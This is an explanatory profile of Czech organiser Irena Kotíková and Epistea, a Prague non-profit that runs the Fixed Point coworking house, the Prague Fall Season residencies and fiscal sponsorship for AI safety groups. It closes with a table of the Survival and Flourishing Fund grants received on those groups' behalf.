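# Irena Kotíková, Epistea and AI safety community building in Prague

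## Who is Irena Kotíková, and what is Epistea?

Irena Kotíková is a Czech community organiser. Since 2022 she has led Epistea, a non-profit in Prague that runs events and a shared workspace and handles money, paperwork and logistics for other groups. Several of those groups work on AI safety, meaning research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Kotíková works on the practical side of the field rather than on research, and her writing and talks are about communities, conferences and venues.

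Much AI safety research happens in small groups outside universities, without a faculty office to handle administration. Many funders will pay a grant only to a legal entity, so somebody has to register one and keep its books. A researcher who moves to Prague from outside the European Union may need a visa, and a summer school needs accommodation and meals as well as lecturers. People in the field call this work operations. A project with no suitable legal entity can use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established non-profit receives the grant on the project's behalf, pays its bills and accounts for the spending, usually for a fee.

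Kotíková came to this work through effective altruism (EA) and the rationality community, two movements that share many people. EA uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. The philosopher Peter Singer describes it as a philosophical social movement for using available resources to maximise the good in CETEP's *Effective Altruism*, the abstract for his September 2024 lecture in Prague. EA donors and members have funded and staffed much AI safety work. The rationality community concentrates on epistemics, the habits and methods by which people and groups form accurate beliefs.

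### Career

In a 2023 talk at EAGxBerlin, an effective altruism conference, Kotíková said she had spent more than twenty years building communities in various fields, the last five in effective altruism and rationality. A listener wrote up the talk as *A New Model for Global Community Building*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, she posts as IrenaK and describes herself as an experienced career coach and a former chairperson of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism.

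Members of the local group around LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, started that association in the second half of 2016. Kotíková's profile does not give dates for her time as chair, but she was active there by late 2020, when the user IrenaK posted a fundraising appeal signed by Kotíková and four colleagues. By then the association had organised a summer school on AI alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and European workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US non-profit that teaches reasoning. The five asked for money mainly to support people with early-stage projects that did not yet qualify for grants, and argued that a donation would fund more work in the Czech Republic because salaries and living costs were low. Epistea later took on a similar role, supporting other people's projects at Prague's lower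 costs.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Kotíková contributed to work that Jan Kulveit had started. iROZHLAS, Czech Radio's news site, describes Kulveit as a mathematician and, in its pandemic coverage, as a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He and a group of researchers and Czech effective altruists built EpidemicForecasting, a website that showed how the epidemic might develop in most countries under different policies. Largely separately from that project, Kulveit advised the Czech government. He helped design its contact-tracing system in March 2020 and later helped create and run the expert group that guided its efforts from March to June 2021.

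Kotíková's part in this work is less clear. Kulveit, writing as Jan K in *What we tried* (2022), thanks about sixty people by name, including Kotíková, but does not say what each of them did. The list covers the forecasting website, public communication and government advice, so it is good evidence that she worked on the Covid projects but no evidence that she advised ministers.

Her part in EAGxPrague is much clearer. EAGx conferences are effective altruism conferences organised by local groups, and this one was held at the Faculty of Arts in Prague on 13–15 May 2022, five years after the city's previous EAGx. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism promised more than 500 participants on its *EAGxPrague 2022* page. Kotíková later shared the actual numbers with other organisers on the forum. Close to the deadline, up to 150 people who had been given a place had not registered, which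 made it hard to admit anyone else or order meals. In the end about 450 people registered and about 410 came. She had planned for ten per cent of them not to come, and about nine per cent didn't. The conference cost roughly £270 a head, including £120 for food, or about £108,000 in total.

The programme had a track on carrying effective altruism into other languages and cultures, which Kotíková has written about at some length. She had often met the view in the movement that the people it wants already read English, so translation adds nothing. She replied that some very capable people do not communicate well in English, and that even competent readers may enjoy a text less, and take less of it to heart, in a second language. She added that much of the material addresses the English-speaking world, so a reader in a small foreign city can conclude that it is meant for somebody else. She argued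 from experience and gave no figures on how many people English-only outreach loses. Her later projects addressed the distance between such readers and the movement by bringing an international community to Prague.

One of those projects was a series of CFAR workshops in Prague, which she led with a colleague. Early on, a forum commenter warned people against the workshops, accusing CFAR of past "gross negligence and utter corporate incompetence" and saying there was little sign that it had changed. Kotíková replied that the warning was fair to post. She said that the CFAR she knew was quite different, though she was not the right person to prove it, and that the organisers knew about the earlier mistakes and meant to learn from them. She added that participants would decide for themselves whether to trust the team for four and a half days. She listed no specific safeguards, so a sceptical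 reader had to rely mainly on her word and her record as an organiser.

### The first Epistea

Kulveit, not Kotíková, started Epistea in 2019 with a small group of collaborators, as an organisation for research and education in rationality and epistemics. Its one completed workshop was the Epistea Summer Experiment, which began on 28 July 2019 in Loutí, in the countryside near Prague. Epistea charged 600 euros for six and a half days and invited "all rationalists" who liked the idea of a playful summer camp.

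The subject was group rationality. In their retrospective, Epistea Summer Experiment, the organisers argued that most teaching in the area trains people to think clearly alone, and that far less is known about how to think well together. They thought this was difficult because people use beliefs for several purposes. A belief can track the truth, and it can also help a group coordinate, as when everyone on a team professes confidence in a plan and therefore sticks to it. Someone who tries to give up all convenient falsehoods may end up with more accurate beliefs but fewer ways of working with others. The organisers wanted to find out how this happens and whether training can help. They thought this was especially urgent for work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), because the problems are too large for anyone to solve alone and people in effective altruism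 had already seen coordination fail.

The team borrowed its method from experiential education, a tradition about forty years old in Czechia, in which people learn by going through a situation instead of hearing about it. Participants played one game about using up a shared resource and another in which teams solved problems while one or two members secretly sabotaged them. In an exercise called the trust-o-meter, participants practised noticing their gut sense of how far they trusted someone and calibrating it over time. They also attended ordinary classes, including one on the team's own technique for settling conflicts between a person's different motives.

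The organisers judged the week a success. Half of the participants rated two of the coordination games "extremely useful", and on average participants reported about eight more people they would feel comfortable asking for help with a rationality-related task. This evidence is thin because it comes from a survey at the end of the event, when enthusiasm tends to be high, and the organisers called the sample small. They had also picked people with earlier training, such as CFAR alumni and members of a Moscow rationality group, partly to avoid trying untested material on anyone prone to mental health problems. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the results weak evidence of how newcomers would respond.

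In the retrospective, the organisers wrote that scheduling the workshop back to back with the alignment summer school was "a logistical nightmare". They also wrote that they had overestimated how much physical exertion the participants could take and had prepared some activities at the last minute, which cut into their own rest. These were failures of planning and logistics, the kind of work that the later Epistea would do for other people.

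Epistea planned to hold a series of rationality workshops in 2020, but the pandemic prevented this, and most of the original staff moved on. Some of the activities were later used at the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a summer programme for mathematically talented students.

### The relaunch of 2022

In 2022 Kotíková was looking for an organisation to fiscally sponsor projects she was about to begin. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, posted on the forum in May 2023, she and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea for this purpose as an umbrella organisation that she would lead. The name was still in some use, as Czech effective altruists had welcomed visitors to a coworking space called Epistea in the week before EAGxPrague.

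Kotíková co-founded the relaunched Epistea, but not the original organisation, which Kulveit and his collaborators created in 2019. In Epistea's own history, she first appears three years later, looking for a sponsor. She and Kulveit created the relaunched Epistea as an umbrella organisation with a different purpose and largely different staff, and she has run it from the start. Calling her the "founder of Epistea" without giving a date also credits her with the 2019 work.

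The announcement came about a year after the fact. By May 2023 the "new" organisation had already opened Fixed Point, its coworking and event house, and had run a first Prague Fall Season, an autumn programme of residencies and events. In Berlin that year Kotíková admitted that starting the organisation, the house and the programme together had been too much to do well, and that one of the three was always taking a back seat. Her first piece of advice to other organisers was to set up invoicing, reimbursements and policies beforehand, since these look secondary and cost a great deal of time later. (She also took on a separate venture, as managing director of a château that she wanted to use for events.)

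### Services, staff and money

Epistea calls itself a service organisation. As a fiscal sponsor, it manages a project's payments, accounting and overall finances. Its administrative staff book travel and accommodation, process reimbursements and applications, and help with visas. It also organises conferences, retreats and workshops, and takes on other operations work as needed. It accepts clients from anywhere in the world but particularly recommends its services to projects in the European Union, where it is based. Its AI safety clients in 2023 were Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group; PIBBSS, a research programme that brings scholars from other sciences into AI alignment; and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS), which had run back to back with the 2019 workshop.

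Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors at that point. Jana Meixnerová was head of programmes and Viktorie Havlíčková was head of operations. The others were a facilities manager for the house, a user experience specialist, an interior designer, an operations associate and two people on special projects. None of them had a research title. Having an interior designer on such a small team suggests that Kotíková takes the rooms where people meet seriously.

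Epistea's choice of clients links it to the Epistea of 2019. It supports projects in "existential security", its term for a state in which risks of human extinction or permanent collapse are low, and in epistemics, rationality and effective altruism. It says it wants to help with "clear thinking and scale-sensitive caring", where the latter presumably means caring about a problem in proportion to its size. According to the announcement, actions in sensitive areas such as reducing existential risk "often follow from good epistemics".

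This is a plausible enough reason for teaching people to reason together, as the first Epistea did, because people who misjudge a danger are likely to respond to it badly. It does less to explain a business that handles visas and bookkeeping, since filing a report on time doesn't improve anyone's judgement. The argument for that business has to depend on its clients. If Epistea picks groups that think well about important risks, the hours it saves them go into better work. The announcement doesn't describe how Epistea chooses them, though this version of the argument depends on that choice.

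In May 2023 Epistea had no institutional funding to support the organisation as a whole. It relied on grants for particular projects and on overhead fees from other projects that it supported. It called this arrangement "not ideal" and appealed for a long-term funder. Overhead income rises and falls with the grants that clients win, but an operations team has to be in place before a client arrives and stay on between projects. If funders cut back, Epistea would lose income from both its own programmes and its clients.

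The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, later paid for the fifth edition of the summer school, a four-day conference for 120 participants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record lists the sponsor, "Epistea, z.s.", as the recipient. The abbreviation stands for *zapsaný spolek*, a registered association under Czech law. On its forum profile, Epistea calls itself an "umbrella organization" and invites inquiries from projects that need infrastructure.

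## How did Kotíková try to build a community in Prague?

Besides its work for clients, Epistea ran a large project of its own, the Prague Fall Season. Kotíková and her colleagues came up with the idea just after EAGxPrague in May 2022. On Epistea's website for the programme, *Prague Fall Season* (2022), they wrote that it had been a shame to have everyone in town for only a weekend, and that they would turn it into twelve weeks. They had about four months to prepare a building, fill it with people and set up an organisation to run it.

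### The season model

Kotíková explained her thinking at EAGxBerlin the following year. No recording of the talk appears to be public. The fullest account is a listener's notes, *A New Model for Global Community Building*, so some of the wording may be the listener's.

Kotíková began by defining community building, because she thought people should agree on their terms before they argue. She defined it as creating opportunities for people "to meet, learn, and create new connections, things, and projects". The people they meet can be friends or professional contacts, new or already known. What they learn depends on the community, and might be the philosophy of effective altruism or a reasoning technique. An organiser can provide and count these opportunities, but it is much harder to measure whether anyone does better work because of them.

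In a season, organisers bring many people, events and projects to one place for a few months, and then most of the people leave. Most effective altruism groups instead belong to a university, a city or a country and run more or less all year. A core of regulars takes in newcomers a few at a time, and over the years the members develop shared habits and knowledge. Kotíková compared a season to the way a person might concentrate on a career for a while, then on health, then on friends, because nobody can do everything well at once. Her team credited Elizabeth Garrett, who advised the project, with the original idea of seasons for both individuals and communities.

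The argument for seasons is that they bring many people to one place at the same time. People already arrange their own meetings and small events around the big effective altruism conferences in London and San Francisco, because everyone is in town. But the period is short, few people know that it is worth staying on, and hardly anyone provides desks or housing for those who do. If organisers announce a season well ahead, people can plan to overlap. The team called the autumn's events a Schelling point, a game theory term for a choice that people converge on without negotiating because each expects the others to make it. With seasons, people could have the benefits of a hub for part of the year and live wherever they liked for the rest. The organisers hoped that other places would hold seasons too, perhaps the Bay Area in winter.

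They also suggested that seasons might reduce air travel among people who already fly often. That would happen only if one long trip replaced several short ones, and a programme that attracts hundreds of brief visits could easily increase air travel instead.

### Why Prague?

Kotíková wanted an alternative to Oxford and the Bay Area that was easier for people from mainland Europe to reach and had a different culture. EU citizens can work in Prague without a permit. The organisers said that citizens of many other countries could come for three months without a visa, and that people from Eastern Europe or Asia who struggled to enter Britain or the United States could often get a Czech visa. Living costs were low enough that people could experiment for a while without a full salary. The organisers also thought Prague was calmer than the established hubs, with less competition for attention,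 but conceded that anyone who felt too steady and unambitious might do better in Silicon Valley.

Other reasons had more to do with timing. Participants in EAGxPrague had liked the city. Funding seemed to be available, including from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Kotíková also credited William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, with inspiring her to "think big".

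Prague's effective altruists and rationalists had already long met and worked in rooms behind a teahouse in the Karlín district. The notice *SSC Meetups Everywhere* invited readers of the blog Slate Star Codex to the "Rationalist coworking space Epistea" on Wednesday, 25 September, which matches the 2019 calendar. By the summer of 2022, the organisers counted around twenty people working full-time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and about a hundred in the wider community. They ranked Prague below London and the Bay Area as a hub, but thought it probably matched or exceeded every other city in mainland Europe.

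Some readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned its claims. A commenter from Berlin reported that a quick headcount there had found more than thirty people working full-time in effective altruism. The two counts may use different criteria, but they suggest that Prague's community was no larger than Berlin's.

Another commenter worried that donors might pay new hubs in different cities to attract the same people, doubling the spending for little gain, much as American states outbid each other for companies. But the commenter suspected that a smaller hub would mostly draw people from nearby or people without a hub, and proposed giving these people priority for residencies.

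Kulveit replied that the commenter had misread the project, which was more about the season than about a hub. He said Prague had had a coworking space since about 2017, earlier than almost anywhere else, and already had about fifteen full-time workers. People there had concentrated on "doing the work" and neglected to promote the place, so the season would make an existing community better known. He also argued against having a single giant hub. If effective altruism became a target in America's culture wars, for instance, a movement concentrated in America would suffer from both the hostility and its own members' reactions to it.

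His reply answers the charge of founding a redundant hub better than it answers the worry about competition. A season takes people for weeks instead of permanently, so other cities lose less. One applicant, who led a small group far from any hub, wrote that the attraction was spending time among other effective altruists, not moving to Prague. If most residents were like that, the season added something that their home cities could not offer. But Epistea's public figures do not include where its residents came from, so it is unclear from them whether the programme mainly reached isolated people or moved well-connected ones around.

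### The autumn of 2022

The core of the season was a residency of up to three months. Epistea offered residents a stipend, a desk and a retreat outside the city, and reimbursed their travel and housing. Tee Barnett also coached them. Kotíková counted 27 residents, who stayed for 9.2 weeks on average. Their work included animal welfare, AI safety, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and communications. Some arrived with a project and others came to look for one.

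They worked at Fixed Point, a villa that Epistea had fitted out for the season. It had about 50 desks with monitors, and room for 70 to 80 people if some used the couches. Epistea counted more than 70 events, including regular meetups, small discussion groups, a retreat for community builders from Eastern Europe, and AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants research AI safety in teams.

The biggest attraction was a series of four CFAR workshops that Kotíková ran with John Steidley. They had 137 participants and 19 staff and instructors. Before the series, CFAR had held no workshops for almost three years because of the pandemic. Kingsley (2025), in *2022 Czech Workshops*, judged the series a success and wrote that it had "kept the fire going" for CFAR's public workshops. This is CFAR's view of its own events, and Kingsley gives no results for the participants. The series did at least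 let CFAR try new material alongside the old.

The number of people the season attracted is less clear. Kotíková told her Berlin audience that the team had tracked about 150 visitors besides the residents and had added some 357 people to the season's Slack workspace. Epistea (2023) reported 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors when it announced the next season. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) reports that 350 people visited the house.

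Epistea has not publicly reconciled these numbers, but they may count different things. Two of the 27 residents may have left too early to count as long-term. The Slack total probably includes staff, locals and people who came only for a workshop, and the 350 could be the same total rounded down. The 150 tracked visitors, 137 workshop participants and 19 workshop staff add up to 306, which would explain "over 300", though some people probably belonged to more than one of these groups. The number of residents is a better guide to how many outsiders spent substantial time in Prague than the larger numbers, which measure reach.

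The organisers aimed to have an average of 30 to 60 extra people in Prague for longer stays. Twenty-seven residents at 9.2 weeks each make about 248 weeks, or roughly 20 residents at any one time over a twelve-week season. To reach the lower end of the target, Epistea would have needed about ten other long-stay visitors throughout the season. It may have had them, since some non-residents stayed for a long time. The house held 55 to 60 people at its fullest, but that figure probably includes staff and local members.

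### What went wrong, and what Kotíková concluded

In Berlin, Kotíková was open about the faults. She had decided in May to launch the season in September, and she acknowledged the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. She presented the short notice as a deliberate choice, since the alternative was to wait a year and a half for a more polished start. The deadline for the residency was 10 August, and one person commented on the announcement to ask when applicants would hear back, because a stay like that needs planning well in advance.

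Kotíková found it a strain to launch three things at once. She also found it hard to keep the place intellectually stimulating for people with different interests who kept coming and going. Residents told the organisers afterwards that they had wanted more guidance about what Epistea expected of them and what they could expect in return. This is unsurprising, since the residency had been open to people who wanted a change of scenery or needed inspiration for a big decision.

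Kotíková advised organisers to set up the paperwork in advance and to write down the norms of the place, from the cleaning schedule to how people should treat one another. Members of an old local group learn these norms over time, but a temporary international group has no shared past to rely on. She said that Epistea had been lucky to avoid serious problems and had not been fully prepared for them. She also advised organisers to tell participants early and clearly what to expect, and to look after themselves with breaks, time alone and clear limits on their duties, because constantly attending to other people's needs is tiring.

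She ended by urging effective altruists and rationalists, who tend to analyse at length, to act before they are certain. She advised them to start with a hypothesis, accept an imperfect first attempt, ask for feedback and improve.

This advice is in tension with her lessons, three of which are about doing more before opening day. The two are compatible if organisers distinguish what they can learn only by trying from what they could know beforehand. Nobody could be sure that people would spend an autumn in Prague until someone tried it. But it was foreseeable that guests would expect prompt reimbursement, especially for someone who had just run a conference for 410 people. Trial and error is a particularly bad way to develop rules for handling misconduct, because the errors harm participants.

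In hindsight, though, there is a good argument for her haste. FTX, one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, while the season was still running. If Kotíková had taken the extra year and a half, she would have had to look for money after the collapse.

Learning from a first attempt also requires measuring how it went. Kotíková presented counts of people, weeks, desks and events. These fit her definition of community building and show that she could attract an international crowd at short notice. But they don't help much in judging whether residents got more done in Prague than they would have at home, which a funder would want to know before paying for a second season.

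### Paying for Fixed Point

When the season ended, Epistea still had the house. It has five floors, with meeting rooms, two large kitchens, a common room for about 60 people, a small gym, a nap room and a garden. The house's name refers to fixed-point theorems, mathematical results about values that a function leaves unchanged. Epistea explained that these theorems appear in almost every area that people in the house work on.

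A season filled the building for only about three months, but Epistea had to cover its costs all year. Epistea subsidised the space in 2022, but by May 2023 it was moving to paid membership. A dedicated desk was priced at 880 euros a month, including lunches, snacks and 24-hour access. Epistea based the price on the monthly cost of running the house and offered discounts to students and people with unstable incomes. If members had taken all 50 desks at the full price, it would have received 44,000 euros a month. It could not count on filling the desks outside the season, and every discount reduced its income, so it was still looking for a long-term funder.

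Visitors could sleep next door in a ten-bed guest house. In an undated manual, Fixed Point lists dormitory beds from 30 euros a night and says it set its prices to cover costs. At those rates, three weeks with a desk and the cheapest bed would have cost about 1,250 euros before any discount. That may be reasonable for a researcher whose employer pays, but it is a lot of money for a student from Eastern Europe, and Prague was supposed to be easier for such students to reach than London.

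One participant in the 2022 season, who later worked from other offices as a travelling researcher, called the house "by far, the best office space I've been to" and praised the nearby park, restaurants and cheesecake.

### The 2023 season and the Epistea Residency

Epistea's changes to the second season partly addressed the complaints about the first. It ran the programme from 1 September until mid-December and narrowed the subject to existential security, epistemics and rationality. It also asked participants to share the cost of the house. In a later update, Epistea (2023) invited short-term visitors but said it had no money to support their stay.

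The residency changed most between 2022 and 2023. Epistea now wanted teams of three to five people, each team with a defined project, instead of individuals with assorted interests. The teams would spend ten weeks at Fixed Point, from 18 September to 25 November, and work on their projects for at least twenty hours a week. By the end, they had to reach a major milestone or deliver something concrete, such as a paper, a course, a workshop or a piece of software.

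Epistea compared the programme to PIBBSS and to SERI MATS, which trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors. Epistea's programme focused on rationality rather than alignment, but it welcomed projects that advanced both. In *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023), the organisers argued that work on new methods of reasoning had slowed because the rationality community had turned to direct work on AI risk. They thought this shift was a mistake because, in their view, many of the problems that powerful AI may bring depend on how clearly people can think, particularly in groups.

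The suggested topics included rebuilding the theory of applied rationality from its foundations and developing ways for groups to coordinate without relying on convenient false beliefs, a problem left over from Epistea's 2019 workshop. A team could also write simple explanations of the transition to advanced AI for the general public, or build an AI tool to help with double crux, a CFAR technique in which two people who disagree look for the underlying belief that would change both their minds. The provisional mentors included Kulveit and Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders.

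Epistea again had trouble with timing. It had planned to open applications in June and choose the teams in early July, but it extended the deadline to 24 July and promised answers by the beginning of August. This left successful applicants about six or seven weeks to arrange a ten-week stay in Prague. In July, Epistea still did not know how much it could contribute to travel, housing or salaries. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to pay for part of the programme, but teams had to apply to it separately. Kotíková had learned to set clear expectations early, but this was difficult without secure funding.

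LessWrong readers discussed how to tell whether the residency had worked. One commenter said that self-improvement schools can convince students they are getting stronger without ever testing it, and asked for concrete results that other participants could replicate. Another answered that demanding quick, visible proof would eliminate many valuable things, such as learning to take a moral stand while people are shouting. A third argued that good training in this area tends to raise a person's rate of growth in something hard to measure, say from 15 to 80 per cent a year, and that little of this would show after two months. The sceptics then asked what other sign they should look for.

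The growth-rate argument is a fair objection to testing people at the end of the residency, but it makes a later test easier. After three years, someone who improves by 15 per cent a year is about one and a half times as good, while someone who improves by 80 per cent a year is nearly six times as good. That difference should be visible in what people have done since. The residency was due to finish three years ago, and Epistea does not appear to have published a follow-up that looks for it.

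Epistea does not seem to have published a list of the teams or their results either. In its update before the season, it was preparing to welcome 30 residents. If they came in teams of three to five, there should have been six to ten projects. Some of the papers or tools may well exist under their authors' names, with no mention of Prague. But Epistea had asked every team for an output or a milestone, so a list of those would have given outsiders something to judge.

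There are few other signs of the second season. *Prague, Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023) lists a planned meetup at Fixed Point that autumn for readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. The season lacked the main attraction of 2022, CFAR's mainline workshops, which had not returned to Czechia by September 2025, when Kingsley wrote about them. Two people asked for a calendar of events under Epistea's update, but nobody answered them there.

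There is no public sign of a third season in 2024 or later. There is also no public notice that Fixed Point has closed, and no recent evidence that it is open. On its undated forum profile, Epistea still describes itself as running both.

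## What has Epistea done for AI safety research and teaching?

Epistea's work for other groups is better documented than its own later programmes, mostly because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety, publicly lists the projects it supports and the charity that receives the money for each. The fund recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. In its main rounds from 2022 to 2025, it recommended about $3.2 million in grants with Epistea as the receiving charity. Of this, $229,000 was for Epistea itself and the rest was for seven sponsored projects.

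### How a grant reaches a research group

The 2025 grant to Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), the Prague research group that Kulveit leads, followed the procedure described in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An applicant first asks for a Speculation Grant, an advance that also guarantees the application a place in the main round. ACS received $30,000 this way. Twelve evaluators then estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each project, and revised their estimates as they discussed them. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to rely on each evaluator. Software turned these estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn could then adjust.

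The fund allocated $706,000 to ACS. It lists "Epistea, z.s." as the receiving charity and general support of ACS as the purpose. Epistea therefore records the money in its own accounts but has to spend it on ACS.

ACS was not guaranteed the whole sum. The fund offered $306,000 of it as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. The matching rate varies between pledges, but at one to one, ACS would have to raise another $306,000 elsewhere to collect it all. The fund also warns that a recommendation may fall through if the grant is too difficult or slow for Tallinn to finalise. That risk is presumably lower for a project with a registered sponsor and orderly accounts.

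Convergence Analysis, an American non-profit that sponsors several AI safety teams, lists a sponsor's duties in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Once the money arrives, the sponsor holds it, provides contracts, enables the team to pay salaries and expenses, files returns, and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. If a researcher travels to a conference, for example, the sponsor checks the claim, pays it from the project's balance and records it in the accounts. The team decides what to research and whom to send.

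Some fiscal sponsors restrict what a project may buy, while others leave most daily decisions to the team, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). The same guide puts typical American fees at 5–15 per cent of a project's revenue. Sponsors usually charge 10–15 per cent for full administration and 4–9 per cent if they do little more than process donations. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, typically takes 5–10 per cent.

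Epistea's own rate is unclear. It mentioned its overhead fees when it announced its relaunch but gave no percentage. If it charged the same as Ashgro, it would have earned between about $150,000 and $295,000 over four years from the $2.95 million that the fund recommended for its sponsored projects. Even the higher figure is only about $74,000 a year, which would cover little of its staff's pay.

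### The grants from 2022 to 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended the first of these grants, $425,000 for ACS, in the year of the relaunch. Epistea does not appear in the fund's recommendations for the second half of that year (*SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*, 2022), but it appears in every main round from 2023 to 2025.

| Project | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
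|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $425,000 | $243,500 | $64,000 | $706,000 | $1,438,500 |
| PIBBSS | – | $646,000 | – | – | $646,000 |
| AI Futures Project | – | – | $505,000 | – | $505,000 |
| Epistea itself | – | $229,000 | – | – | $229,000 |
| Sentinel | – | – | $131,000 | – | $131,000 |
| Live Theory | – | – | – | $128,000 | $128,000 |
| Simplex | – | – | $74,000 | – | $74,000 |
| Amplifying AI Safety | – | – | – | $30,000 | $30,000 |
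| **All** | **$425,000** | **$1,118,500** | **$774,000** | **$864,000** | **$3,181,500** |

These are recommendations, and $376,000 of the 2025 column depends on matching donations to ACS and Live Theory. The totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its round reports add up to about $115 million for the same rounds, and Epistea was the recipient for a little under 3 per cent of that.

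The table may be missing some grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list (2023) for the second half of 2023 includes awards from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest funder was Tallinn. The list did not yet name the receiving charity for dozens of those awards, and some of them may have gone through Epistea. The table also stops before 2026. The fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn, and the research group Epoch AI already lists a grant from the fund dated October 2026 on its page *Our funding*.

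Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records, lists two more grants, made in 2025 by other funders. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $326,630 for ILIAD Odyssey, a conference on the theory of AI alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $115,000 for the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS). Including these second-hand figures, the total is about $3.6 million.

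Lightspeed Grants paid the $229,000 for Epistea itself in two instalments, as general support. Epistea had appealed for long-term funding, but the fund did not provide it. Its lists for 2024 and 2025 include money only for Epistea's clients.

### Alignment of Complex Systems

ACS accounts for 45 per cent of the money in the table and is the only project that appears in all four years. According to the 2026 staff page of PAIR, a summer programme on AI and rationality for people aged 16 to 21, ACS belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague. Kulveit works there on making AI serve human interests, drawing partly on active inference and hierarchical agency.

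Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a living thing constantly predicts what it will sense, then either corrects the prediction or acts to make it come true. Hierarchical agency concerns agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of people who each have their own aims. Most work on alignment is about one AI system and one person or group whose wishes it should follow. ACS studies what happens when there are many of each, at different levels, and their aims conflict. The first Epistea's 2019 workshop dealt with similar questions among people.

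The group also studies gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose control over their future little by little, without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives people some influence over them. If AI takes over more of those roles, institutions could pay less attention to what people want, even if each step looks reasonable. Technical alignment alone would not prevent this, since an AI system that does what a company asks may still help make the company's workers unnecessary.

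Another subject is the psychology of language models, which includes questions such as whether a model has stable traits and a consistent picture of itself, and how far these carry over between conversations. The group was hiring in October 2025.

Kulveit's group and its collaborators did all of this research and wrote the papers, while Epistea received the grants and handled the administration. Epistea did not say in its announcement why ACS, which belongs to an academic centre, uses an outside sponsor. One likely reason is speed and flexibility, since a small association can often hire and spend under simpler rules than a public research institute.

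Kulveit, who helped to relaunch Epistea, leads its largest client, ACS. There is nothing improper in this, and the fund publishes both names side by side, but ACS probably did not choose Epistea by comparing it with rival sponsors. Its continued use of Epistea is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the service.

ACS's funding has also been erratic. The fund's recommendation fell to $64,000 in 2024 and then rose to $706,000 in 2025. Of the 2025 sum, $689,000 came from a panel of three evaluators that the fund calls the Freedom Track, and $17,000 came from the six evaluators on the main panel. The fund says it designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a large grant may depend on who is on the panel. A sponsor that charged 10 per cent would have earned $6,400 from ACS's 2024 grant and up to $70,600 from the next one, but it would have needed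 an accountant in both years.

### PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project

Epistea's other large clients used it for a shorter time. PIBBSS, the interdisciplinary research programme, received two funding recommendations through Epistea in 2023, one for $460,000, in the *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), and one for $186,000. PIBBSS's organisers chose the researchers and the subjects, while Epistea received the money. By 2025 the programme had its own charity, Principles of Intelligence, and the fund recommended $1,014,000 directly to the charity, nearly all of it as a matching pledge.

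The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, followed the same path more quickly. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, published in April 2025. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Epistea as the recipient of $505,000 for the group. A year later, the fund recommended about $2 million to the AI Futures Project directly. Epistea was therefore the group's sponsor for the first of these grants, shortly before the scenario appeared. This arrangement let the group receive charitable money while it was still small, though it would be a stretch to credit Epistea with the scenario.

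This is a sensible use of fiscal sponsorship. A new project can start work before it has a board, bank account and auditor, and set up its own charity once it is large enough to justify the expense. But the business is difficult, because the fastest-growing clients are the most likely to leave. PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project together accounted for more than half of what the fund recommended for Epistea's clients from 2022 to 2024. After both left, ACS made up 82 per cent of the 2025 total.

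The other clients were smaller. Sentinel is a team of forecasters that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, and Simplex studies how neural networks represent the world internally. Neither appears in the fund's 2025 list, under Epistea or any other charity. Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety joined that year. The fund recommended $30,000 for Amplifying AI Safety in 2025, which the project had already been awarded as a Speculation Grant.

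### The Human-Aligned AI Summer School

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) is the main AI safety teaching programme that Epistea has supported. The fifth school ran in Prague from 22 to 25 July 2025. When applications opened, the organisers described it as four days of talks, workshops and discussions on recent alignment research and broader ways of thinking about AI risk. They wanted PhD students, machine learning researchers and talented students, and made a particular effort to reach people with a strong technical background who were new to alignment.

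They planned for 120 participants, so the Long-Term Future Fund's grant comes to about $960 a place, though it may not have been the whole budget. In late June the Human-Aligned AI Summer School still had places and some money to help participants with their costs, and its organisers asked readers to spread the word. Interest wasn't necessarily low, since the organisers accepted people on a rolling basis and said they already had a very strong group.

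The sixth Human-Aligned AI Summer School was scheduled for 13–16 July 2026. The organisers said they would focus more on teaching approaches and frameworks than on presenting the latest results, which suits people entering the field. They planned lectures, workshops and expert panels, mostly technical, and were still confirming speakers when they invited applications.

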